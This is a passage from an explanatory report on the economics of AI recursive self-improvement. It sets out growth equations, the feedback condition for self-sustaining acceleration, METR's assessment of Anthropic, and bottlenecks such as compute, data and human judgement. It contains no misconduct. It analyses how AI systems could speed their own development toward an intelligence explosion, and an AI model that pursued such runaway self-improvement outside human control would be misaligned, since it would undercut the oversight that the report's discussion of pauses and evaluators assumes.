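The economist Charles Jones published a widely used version of this equation in 1995. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI, with research raising algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a laboratory learns to train an equally good model with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. By one simple measure, based on the training needed to match GPT-2, algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

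The equation is:

Yearly gain in efficiency = L^λ × A^φ

L is research effort, which for now means the work of human researchers, and A is the efficiency they have reached so far. The exponents λ and φ are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If λ is 0.5, 1% more research effort produces about 0.5% more progress each year, perhaps because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures the effect of past discoveries, which can help by giving researchers better tools but also use up the easy improvements.

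Suppose φ is 0.5 and algorithmic efficiency quadruples. The absolute yearly gain only doubles, so the percentage growth rate halves. If λ is also 0.5, the laboratory would need four times as much research effort to restore the old growth rate.

Economists call this diminishing returns, and it seems to be normal in research. Cunningham and his co-authors cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, as evidence that φ is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required more and more research. Studies of software and AI algorithms, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), also find that past discoveries alone don't make progress accelerate.

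### Fading, steady and accelerating growth

The table shows what happens if research effort never changes and algorithmic efficiency starts out growing at a rate of 40% a year.

| φ | First fourfold gain | Second fourfold gain | Third fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 1.5 | 2.5 years | 15 months | 7.5 months |

When φ is below one, the growth rate falls toward zero, although efficiency never stops rising. When φ is exactly one, growth is exponential. When φ is above one, each gain speeds up the next by more than the increasing difficulty slows it, so growth accelerates without outside help (self-sustaining acceleration).

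With φ at 1.5, each fourfold gain takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into five years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Such an explosion requires φ to stay above one forever. If φ drops below one after the second gain, efficiency will still have risen 16-fold in under four years, but growth will then start to slow.

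A laboratory can also speed up without self-sustaining acceleration. If φ is 0.5 and the laboratory doubles its staff, growth jumps and then fades again from the higher level. Someone who measured progress only before and after the jump could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

### Adding AI to the research staff

So far research effort has come only from people. Cunningham's team replace L with a broader measure of effort that combines people, AI agents and experimental compute. More efficient algorithms produce a more capable model, which adds to the effort that finds the next algorithms.

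A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency now affects progress in two ways. It changes the difficulty of research directly, as before, by φ. It also raises AI capability by some percentage c, which raises research effort by r for every 1% of capability, which raises progress by λ for every 1% of effort. Growth accelerates if the total is above one:

φ + λ × r × c > 1

Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ gives the same condition in a more useful form:

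λ ÷ (1 − φ) × r × c > 1

The fraction λ ÷ (1 − φ) is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises for each 1% of extra research effort. For AI research to speed itself up without further help, this return, multiplied by the response of research effort to capability and by the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, must exceed one. If φ is above one, growth accelerates even without this loop.

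### One ECI point, 15% more research

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and estimate as many of the condition's terms as they can. They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. From data on many models, they estimate that the response of capability to efficiency is 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.065 ECI points.

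They found almost no direct evidence on how much a more capable model adds to research effort, so they worked out how much it would have to add for AI research to speed itself up without further help. Since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about one, each ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

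To see why 15% is the dividing line, suppose a laboratory permanently adds 1% to its research effort by hiring:

1. Algorithmic efficiency eventually ends up 1% higher than it would have been.
2. The laboratory's models score 0.065 points higher.
3. At 15% a point, the better models add 0.065 × 15%, or about 1%, to research effort.

The last step supplies as much extra effort as the hiring did, so each later round is just as large. If each point adds only 9%, the second round is 0.59% and the third is 0.34%, and all the rounds add up to about 2.4%. The laboratory then gets more than twice the benefit it would have had without AI, but the effect levels off.

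The 9% figure is the researchers' estimate for the period since coding agents appeared. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside the first version of Claude Code in February 2025. The researchers assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded. They think the staff's figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point was probably lower still.

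### How firm are these numbers?

The estimate of 1 for the return to research is very uncertain. The table shows how the condition changes with the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, assuming that research effort triples each year and the response of capability stays at 6.5. All four growth rates come from studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The percentages are continuous rates, so each gives slightly faster growth than the same rate compounded yearly.

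| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point | Uplift needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 0.8 | 18% | 19-fold |
| 3 times a year | 1.0 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5 times a year | 1.1 | 13% | 9-fold |
| 10 times a year | 2.1 | 7% | 3-fold |

In the last row, the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported would be more than enough. The calculation therefore gives opposite answers depending on which published estimate of algorithmic progress one uses. The lowest estimate and the threefold one are for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, while the other two cover the whole process.

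Growth in research effort is hard to measure too. Headcounts at AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, but they include salespeople and lawyers. The companies don't publish what they spend on AI agents for research, and that spending has probably changed a great deal. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If such agents made up 5% of a laboratory's research spending and kept growing at that rate, research effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. Unless algorithmic efficiency also grew faster, the return to research would fall to about 0.7, and each ECI point would have to add 21%.

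The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how research effort responds to capability, because it relies on staff guessing their own productivity at engineering, which is only part of research. An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend. Cunningham and his co-authors point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the latest points are probably worth more than 9% even if the average was lower.

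They also suggest a way to estimate this response without asking anyone. If a company spends its money efficiently, the share of its research spending that goes on running AI equals the percentage by which 1% more AI labour raises research effort. A study by Epoch AI implies that one ECI point has the same effect as running 15% to 30% more AI labour. For one ECI point to raise research effort by 15%, a company would therefore have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI. No laboratory is known to be near that level, but the study dates from 2023, and its result combines two sets of experiments on different models.

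The figure of 6.5 comes from the link between training compute and ECI scores. Applying it to algorithmic efficiency as well assumes that halving the compute a model needs is as good as doubling the compute available. However, algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. If better algorithms need ever-larger runs to be useful, ECI scores would respond less to efficiency gains once compute stopped growing, and self-sustaining acceleration by definition has to work without growth in compute. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their employers kept buying more chips, and might find methods for smaller runs if they had to.

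### Does the November evidence change the sum?

Cunningham's paper appeared in September 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic's staff have since reported a twelvefold gain, according to The Indian Express, which happens to equal the uplift that the central calculation requires over 16 points. But the internal model they were using presumably scores well above Claude Opus 4.8, so the gain would be spread over more points. If that model scored 25 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain would be 10% a point.

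The most recent gain looks larger, because the staff's figure for Claude Mythos 5 was only half as high. If research effort really doubled between the two models, the condition holds as long as they are less than 4.5 points apart.

But informal polls can't support such a precise conclusion, and they describe individuals rather than the laboratory's research effort. If the twelvefold gain applies to only half of a researcher's work, the overall gain is 1.8-fold, or under 4% per point over 16 points. METR's Thomas Kwa derived a 2.8-fold gain from the eightfold increase in code, which gives about 6% per point, though others at METR dispute his estimate.

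METR's finding that models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before seems like better evidence, since it doesn't rely on staff opinions. In Cunningham's model, a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 ECI points a year, and the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute adds about 10. Multiplying that total of 17 by 1.9 gives about 32 points a year. If compute still supplies 10, algorithms must supply 22, about three times as many as before. These rates are for the industry, not Anthropic, and better training data could account for some of the gain. Still, a doubling of the overall pace may mean that algorithmic progress has sped up by much more than a factor of two.

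METR's result doesn't settle whether the acceleration can sustain itself. A feedback loop with a strength of two-thirds, well below the threshold for sustaining itself, would eventually make algorithmic efficiency grow three times as fast as outside inputs alone would. The result might therefore come from a strong loop that is still below the threshold or from one that has crossed it. To find out which, Anthropic would have to hold staff and compute constant and see whether the pace keeps rising, and it has no reason to run that experiment.

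The same ambiguity affects the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the term means progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. She also says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A laboratory could cross the threshold while its feedback loop was still too weak for that.

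The length of the speed-up is some evidence for a strong loop. METR argues, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. A steady supply of new inputs could explain that, though. *Iron Makes Iron* cites critics who observe that Anthropic's gains seem to come from capital spending on compute, which is growing even faster. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer these critics, because it leaves out the compute that runs research agents.

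Anthropic could narrow the uncertainty by publishing more data. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they most need from AI companies: the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the division of research spending between people and different kinds of compute, and direct measures of what models contribute. According to thezvi, the data Anthropic showed METR included records of algorithmic efficiency, so METR could probably make a much better calculation than anyone else outside the company.

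### Where Good's argument fails

Jones's equation shows why an intelligence explosion would not necessarily follow once a machine could design better machines. I. J. Good claimed, without any such calculation, that it "unquestionably" would, in a passage that *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reprints.

Suppose AI does all the research in a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the amount of research those chips can do. If the return to research is 0.7, the laboratory needs 2^(1 ÷ 0.7), or about 2.7, times as much research after each doubling to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. It has only twice as much, so progress slows down and there is no explosion, even though every model designs a better one.

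Acceleration can also begin while people still do essential work. Suppose 1% more AI labour raises total research effort by 0.6%, and people account for the rest. Suppose also that the return to research is 2 and that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the AI labour. The loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is above 1, so growth accelerates even if the laboratory never hires anyone else. This lasts only as long as the 0.6 holds up, and that figure would fall if the human part of the work became a bottleneck.

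Full automation is therefore a poor warning sign. A policy that takes effect only when AI can build its successor alone might come too late in the second laboratory and would come too early in the first, at least as a response to acceleration.

Cunningham and his co-authors add that acceleration might stay narrow, because the loop needs only the abilities that help to improve AI, such as optimising code. A model could get better at these ever faster while its progress at running a hospital or negotiating a contract stayed slow. Narrow progress might eventually spread, for instance if an AI system looking for higher benchmark scores discovered a way for models to learn new jobs from much less data.

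### Feedback through hardware and investment

The calculation so far holds the stock of chips fixed and includes only one loop. In a second loop within software, if researchers find ways to run models with less compute, the same chips can run more AI researchers, who can look for further reductions. Adding this loop could push a laboratory over the threshold when the main loop alone would not be enough. But in METR's NanoGPT experiments, agents gained less and less from larger budgets, which suggests that this second loop is weak at present.

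Economists have also studied wider feedback loops. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) derived conditions under which automation would make growth in the whole economy accelerate or become explosive, while Eth and Davidson looked at whether improvements in AI software could have that effect on AI progress. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson et al., 2026) covers both. It models research fields as a network in which progress in one can speed up progress in another, and includes an economy that funds the research.

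Progress in AI software and chip design can accelerate when both improve together, even if neither would accelerate alone. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a 1% improvement in either field speeds up its own research by 0.7% and the other field's research by 0.4%. If chips stop improving, software progress slows, because 0.7 is below one. But if both improve by 1%, research in each field speeds up by 1.1%, so both accelerate. When the effects aren't symmetrical, the dominant eigenvalue of the table of effects has to exceed one. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the whole network amplifies a gain.

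Hardware can matter even if chips don't improve, because an AI company can also buy more of them. Better models bring in revenue or investors, the company spends the money on chips and data, and these help to produce better models. If each ECI point raises a company's budget by 7%, this loop has a strength of 0.07 × 6.5, or about 0.46, through training compute alone. Adding the 0.59 from the main loop at 9% a point brings the total to just over one.

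The 7% is hypothetical, and Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the condition with these loops included. Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year, but part of that growth came from customers discovering models that already existed. Investors also fund most of the companies' spending, based on what they expect future models to earn. If investors lost confidence, the loop would weaken even if the models kept improving.

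A single company can double its order of chips without moving the price much, but the whole industry can't. Globally, the investment loop depends on how much AI raises economic output, and the evidence for that effect is much weaker. In a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Loops through the economy are also slower, because they require building power stations and chip factories.

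Whether acceleration counts as self-sustaining depends partly on what we treat as an outside input. A laboratory's progress might fade if it could never buy another chip, but speed up if it could reinvest its earnings. Investors and chip makers would still be helping, but the laboratory's own models would be bringing in the money.

### Waiting for the next model

In these models, a better algorithm helps researchers as soon as they find it. In practice, a laboratory has to test the algorithm, train a new model with it and release the model to its staff. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay. He borrows an idea from the study of epidemics, where a disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person on average. His reproduction number for AI is:

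R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives review, testing and training, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. If a gain could raise productivity by 10% but only 60% of that benefit survives, and research becomes 5% harder, then R is 0.6 × 10 ÷ 5 = 1.2. Small improvements grow from one generation of models to the next when R is above one, as it is here, and shrink when R is below one. Burtsev notes that this condition is closely related to Cunningham's.

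The delay doesn't affect whether R exceeds one, but it limits how fast the gains can grow. However much a laboratory spends, its gains can multiply by at most R in each development cycle. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the gains can grow by at most 50% every six months. Cutting the cycle to three months raises that limit to 125%.

Growth can be far below this limit at first. With an R of 1.5, a six-month cycle and research getting harder at a rate of 20% a year, a small gain grows by only about 9% a year. A laboratory could therefore pass the threshold without anyone noticing from its benchmark scores. Fast progress doesn't prove that a laboratory has passed the threshold, because in Burtsev's basic model, extra money and researchers speed up progress without changing R.

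Burtsev simulates how long AI would take to reach two illustrative levels of capability. If AI doesn't speed up its own research, it reaches the lower level after 24 years, a figure he chose to match surveys of experts, and the higher level after 96.

| Scenario | Years to the lower level | Years to the higher level |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 96 |
| R always below one | 21 | 74 |
| R briefly just above one | 13 | 25 |
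| R well above one | 4.5 | 5 |

The times aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured the quantities behind them. But they show that feedback too weak to sustain itself can still bring the higher level forward by two decades. In the third scenario, R falls back below one well before AI reaches the lower level, yet the brief acceleration still means AI reaches the higher level about 70 years sooner.

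Burtsev also finds that several laboratories can accelerate together when none of them could alone, if they learn enough from one another's work. This resembles the example of software and chips, with laboratories in place of research fields. Even a very good measurement at one company could therefore miss feedback that runs through its competitors.

In all of Burtsev's scenarios, R eventually drops below one, because he assumes that a given approach to AI has only so much room for improvement and that research gets harder without limit as that room runs out. A new architecture or training method could open up more room and start another period of acceleration. Progress might then come in bursts, each ending when human or AI researchers had used up the improvements that the latest breakthrough made possible.

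## What could hold automated research back?

Suppose AI makes 90% of the work on a research project 20 times faster and leaves the other 10% as slow as before. A 100-day project would then take 14.5 days, with 4.5 days for the faster part and 10 for the rest, which is about 6.9 times faster overall. Even infinitely fast AI would leave 10 days of work, so the project could not go more than 10 times faster.

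The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is:

Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. If s rises fivefold to 100, the overall speed-up rises only from 6.9 to 9.2. If s stays at 20 but AI also speeds up half of the remaining work, the overall speed-up rises to 10.3. Once AI is fast, widening the range of work it can do helps more than making it faster still.

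*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models two kinds of progress in AI research. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the work AI can already do, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share falls from 10% to 1%, the maximum speed-up rises from tenfold to a hundredfold, so a bottleneck that matters today may be gone in two years. But the model covers only thinking and leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments, which may persist however good the software is.

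### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

Amdahl's law assumes that every project has to go through the same slow steps. In practice, a laboratory short of chips might plan its experiments more carefully or try ideas on smaller models first. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 10% relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is 2, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about 20% more compute per researcher. If the elasticity is 0.5, it will use only about 5% more, because extra compute is a poor replacement for researchers.

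Economists often use a formula in which this elasticity, σ, is constant:

Research effort = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1 ÷ σ

C is the compute available for experiments, L is the number of researchers (human or AI), and both start at 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L. The table shows how much research effort grows if a laboratory adds researchers but no compute.

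| Researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times as many | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times as many | 1.998 times | 32 times | 270 times |

If the elasticity is 0.5 and compute has a weight of one half in the formula, research effort can at most double. If compute has a weight of 10% instead, effort can grow at most tenfold, and 20 times as many researchers produce 6.9 times the effort, as in the opening example. An elasticity below one therefore guarantees a ceiling, but the height of that ceiling also depends on the weight of compute.

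Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips and AI that can fully replace its researchers. If the elasticity is above one, a shortage of chips doesn't by itself prevent explosive growth, although research must still be productive enough for acceleration to sustain itself. If the elasticity is below one, the fixed stock of chips limits research effort, which rules out explosive growth unless a human staff of constant size could also have produced it. They consider that exception fairly implausible.

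### Experimental compute

Experiments seem to take up most of the computing power that AI companies use for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs, and the other 90% on training that didn't directly produce the weights of a public product. If a company added a million AI researchers, they would have to share the same chips to test their ideas.

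To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek split their spending between researchers and compute up to 2024. Compute was getting much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They fitted two versions of the formula to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

| Version | What researchers need | Estimated elasticity |
|---|---|---|
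| Baseline | Computing power | 2.58 |
| Frontier experiments | Training runs close in size to the best models | −0.10 |

Researchers and compute replace each other easily in the baseline version but hardly at all in the other. The second version's estimated elasticity of substitution is negative, which is impossible in this model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two versions reach opposite results from the same spending figures, which show companies spending a growing share of their budgets on compute. Compute was getting cheaper, so companies seem to have been switching to it because of its price, which suggests a high elasticity. But the best models were growing so quickly that the price of an experiment close to their size rose faster than pay. Companies that spend a growing share of their money on something increasingly expensive probably can't do without it,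 which suggests a low elasticity.

The baseline version has better data but a statistical weakness. If it were correct, accounting for the size of companies' training runs should not have changed the answer, but doing so changed the answer completely.

The frontier version relies on a very rough assumption. A single press report put OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at a third of its training compute, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. In effect, they assumed that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the 90% figure, unless the two sources define research compute very differently. An error of the same factor every year wouldn't affect the result, but the result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

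The disagreement is mostly about whether experiments have to grow with the best models. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from a model a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would need. Some discoveries made on small models also work on large ones, such as Muon, a training rule from the NanoGPT speedrun. Others may not carry over, like a method from Anthropic's agents that made no clear difference to a production model.

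If AI became better than people at predicting which results from small experiments carry over to larger ones, it would ease the shortage without new chips. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help in the frontier version. They make each chip more useful for experiments, but the company also uses them in its best model, so the experiments have to become more ambitious too.

Whitfill and Wu's data also end before AI did much research, so they can't show how well automated researchers would cope with few chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies find out by giving teams random amounts of compute and research labour. Varying the AI labour would be cheaper than moving people around. Companies could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

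### Gains that need bigger training runs

Past progress in algorithms may have depended on growth in training compute, which self-sustaining acceleration cannot rely on. According to an often-cited estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular inventions by training small models and removing one improvement at a time. Most improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. They also overlapped, so a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, not the 21.7 times that multiplying their separate gains would give.

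One change, however, gave a larger advantage in larger training runs. In 2017 the transformer began to replace an older kind of network called the LSTM. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. The balance between model size and amount of training text also mattered more in large runs, and researchers worked out a better balance in 2022.

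Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 training runs and could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the better balance a factor of 3.7, together about 1,300. Everything else they included contributed only a factor of 2.6.

If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of new ideas came from using two ideas in ever larger training runs. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips couldn't make progress that way. They would have to find many improvements that work in training runs of the current size, or another invention as good as the transformer.

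The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated from much smaller models. They also leave out later developments, including reasoning models. The NanoGPT speedrun shows that people can make large gains without bigger training runs, though many of those gains may be smaller on other models.

### Data

A lack of high-quality data could also hold back AI's capabilities, a possibility for which Cunningham and colleagues cite Millidge (2025), among others. Where a program can check the answers, agents can make their own training data by attempting a problem many times and keeping the successes. They can't easily do this to learn how to choose research projects. Suppose a company runs 500 projects a year and needs six months to learn whether each was worth doing. It gets 500 examples a year to learn from, while a model can attempt more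 than 500 programming problems in an hour.

On the other hand, Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, in which case data needn't become a bottleneck. It is hard to tell whether it will, partly because gains from better data can be mistaken for gains from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from earlier studies that better data made training up to three times as efficient, but they consider the figure too uncertain to include in their total. Hardly any estimates exist of what AI companies spend on data, either.

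A shortage of examples would probably affect some abilities much more than others. AI systems might keep improving quickly at optimising code, but improve in research judgement only as fast as companies could collect examples of it.

### Human judgement

At Anthropic, new employees carry out tasks that others have specified, and the most senior employees decide which problems are worth working on. If AI takes over only the specified tasks, more and more work waits for those few senior people.

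The evidence on AI's research judgement is mixed. In one study that Cunningham and colleagues collect, reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's, but another found that AI was weak at both choosing ideas and carrying them out. Recent system cards show models beating people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation tasks, but often failing at complex debugging. Research ideas that look good on paper also have little value until experiments support them.

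Poor judgement slows research most when experiments are scarce. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 1,000 experiments a month. If its researchers choose the experiments and one in ten of their ideas works, it finds 100 improvements. If agents choose and one in fifty of their ideas works, it finds only 20, even if the agents think of ideas a thousand times faster. Agents can make up for poor judgement by trying nearly everything when a program can test their code in a minute, but not when each idea needs a large training run.

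The laboratory could have agents propose ideas and people choose among them, but those people would have to read the proposals. At five minutes each, reading 10,000 proposals would take over 800 hours, or about a month's work for five people.

Agents don't need to match the best researchers' judgement to be useful, since they could filter out the worst proposals. If more than one in ten of the proposals they chose succeeded, the same chips would produce more improvements than when people chose, so better judgement would be a way round the shortage of compute.

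### Time to train and test

Suppose a new generation of models takes three months of research, two of training and one of testing. If AI makes the research ten times faster and the rest stays the same, the total falls from six months to 3.3. More chips can shorten the training, but only up to a point, because each update to the weights depends on the previous one.

Longer tasks mean a longer wait for results. A task that takes a person a month, or about 160 working hours, would take an agent 32 hours if it were five times faster. Many copies can attempt the task at once, but each round of learning depends on their results, so a hundred consecutive rounds would take more than four months.

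Laboratories can shorten the wait by improving an agent's scaffold or extending its training instead of starting a new model from scratch, and by working on several generations at once. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, so new models can arrive much more often than every six months, though each one didn't necessarily help to build the next. A company can also save time by testing less, at the risk of releasing a model with dangerous faults.

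### Growth spurts

AI is unlikely to ease all these limits at once, so progress may come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could happen even if AI keeps improving one part of the work without limit.

Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each of which uses half of the compute, and that AI can improve only the second. Let A₁ and A₂ be the efficiency of the two processes. Since their costs add up, the overall efficiency, A, is given by:

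1 ÷ A = 1 ÷ A₁ + 1 ÷ A₂

If both processes start with an efficiency of 2, overall efficiency starts at 1. The table shows how overall efficiency changes as AI repeatedly doubles the efficiency of the second process.

| A₂ | A | Overall gain from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 8 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 16 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 32 | 1.88 | 6% |

Overall efficiency can't exceed 2, however good the second process becomes. The first doublings could improve AI's research ability enough to bring the next doubling sooner, so the laboratory's progress might accelerate in a self-sustaining way. That acceleration would fade once the second process used so little compute that improving it further hardly mattered.

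A spurt can also end because a process nears its natural limit. For instance, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Agents would stall similarly if they ran out of easy improvements, as in the apple-picking model.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will probably help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making finished models run more efficiently, and less with new architectures. A stall would end if AI learned to improve the other process, or if people improved it with the time AI had saved them.

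### What METR could see

METR had access to figures that outside researchers have to guess. Its findings, reprinted by thezvi, say it saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check which ones came closest to limiting progress.

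This is still better evidence about experimental compute than Whitfill and Wu's estimates, which rely on a guessed ratio. But it supports a weaker claim than thezvi's summary that there are "no clear bottlenecks in the way" of full recursive self-improvement. METR looked one year ahead at a company that is presumably still adding chips, so it might not have noticed a bottleneck that appears only when compute stops growing. Its list also omits human judgement and the time each generation takes, although both could count as limits on algorithmic progress.

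METR nevertheless sees a significant risk that progress will speed up further, since it found neither clear bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns.

### Slowing down on purpose

People can also decide to hold AI research back. KSL reports that on 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. Anthropic also wants the world to have an "AI pause button", according to the headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

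It is too early to tell from METR's figures whether Amodei's call changed anything at his own company, Anthropic, because METR compared a whole year with the period before it, and the year was nearly over when he made the call. Anthropic has commercial reasons to keep going, including a stock market listing that it planned for later in November. It has also committed to admitting outside evaluators, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish argues in the statement reprinted by ETV Bharat that evaluators with more access are better placed to notice an acceleration.

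How much a pause delays progress depends on which work stops. If a company halts large training runs for two months but its agents continue to test ideas on small models, it can use what they found in its next large model and lose less than two months of progress. If it also stops the agents and their experiments, it loses more. If only one company pauses, it can catch up partly by copying what its rivals published during the pause.

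Cancelling a data centre slows research more gradually, by reducing the growth of compute. Shortages of power or money could have the same effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates the effect by assuming that time horizons grow in proportion to compute growth:

Future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

Suppose horizons have been doubling every four months while compute doubled every six. If compute growth then halves to one doubling a year, horizons will double every eight months. A horizon 64 times as long as today's is six doublings away, so it would take four years instead of two.

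The delay is smaller if the slowdown starts later. If compute growth halves a year from now, the first three doublings arrive on time and the other three take two years instead of one, so a 64-fold horizon arrives one year late. The paper applies the formula to OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030. It finds longer delays for longer horizons, and for 80% success than for 50%, because those milestones come later, after more of the slow period.

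Recent progress at Anthropic doesn't fit the formula well, since faster growth in training compute doesn't explain why its pace roughly doubled. If AI research can partly replace growth in training compute, losing a data centre would delay progress less than the formula implies. But research couldn't make up for much of the loss if that data centre was going to run the research agents.

### Forecasts

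Forecasts of automated research depend heavily on how soon these limits start to matter. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has recursive self-improvement leading to superintelligence in 2027, according to Whitfill and Wu. thezvi writes that the twofold speed-up METR found is several months ahead of that scenario, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

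Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on how much of its research Claude leads. In the passage thezvi quotes, he finds that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that near full automation is plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI's target for its own automated researcher is a few months later, in March 2028.

This kind of extrapolation assumes the remaining work is about as easy to automate as the work already automated. If the remainder is mostly choosing projects and waiting for experiments, Claude's share could climb quickly to 90% and then level off. Anthropic's research would still be much faster than today, but people and chips would limit its speed.

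Some forecasters have also been too cautious. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is about 2 times, although METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range.

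## What happens to output and human work when mental tasks become cheap?

A laboratory with excellent software may still have to wait for chips, and a whole economy has many more such bottlenecks. If software designs a house in a minute but builders need six months to put it up, the family moves in only slightly sooner. Software could therefore far outpace people at mental work without incomes rising nearly as much.

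In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described how uneven progress affects prices and jobs, which is now known as cost disease. A simple example is a hypothetical town of 100 workers, where everyone either makes chairs or cuts hair, and people always want equal numbers of chairs and haircuts. At first a worker can produce one chair or one haircut a day. Then workers get faster at making chairs but not at cutting hair.

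| Chairs per worker per day | Workers making chairs | Workers cutting hair | Daily output of each | Price of a haircut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 chair |
| 10 | 9 | 91 | 91 | 10 chairs |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 99 | 100 chairs |

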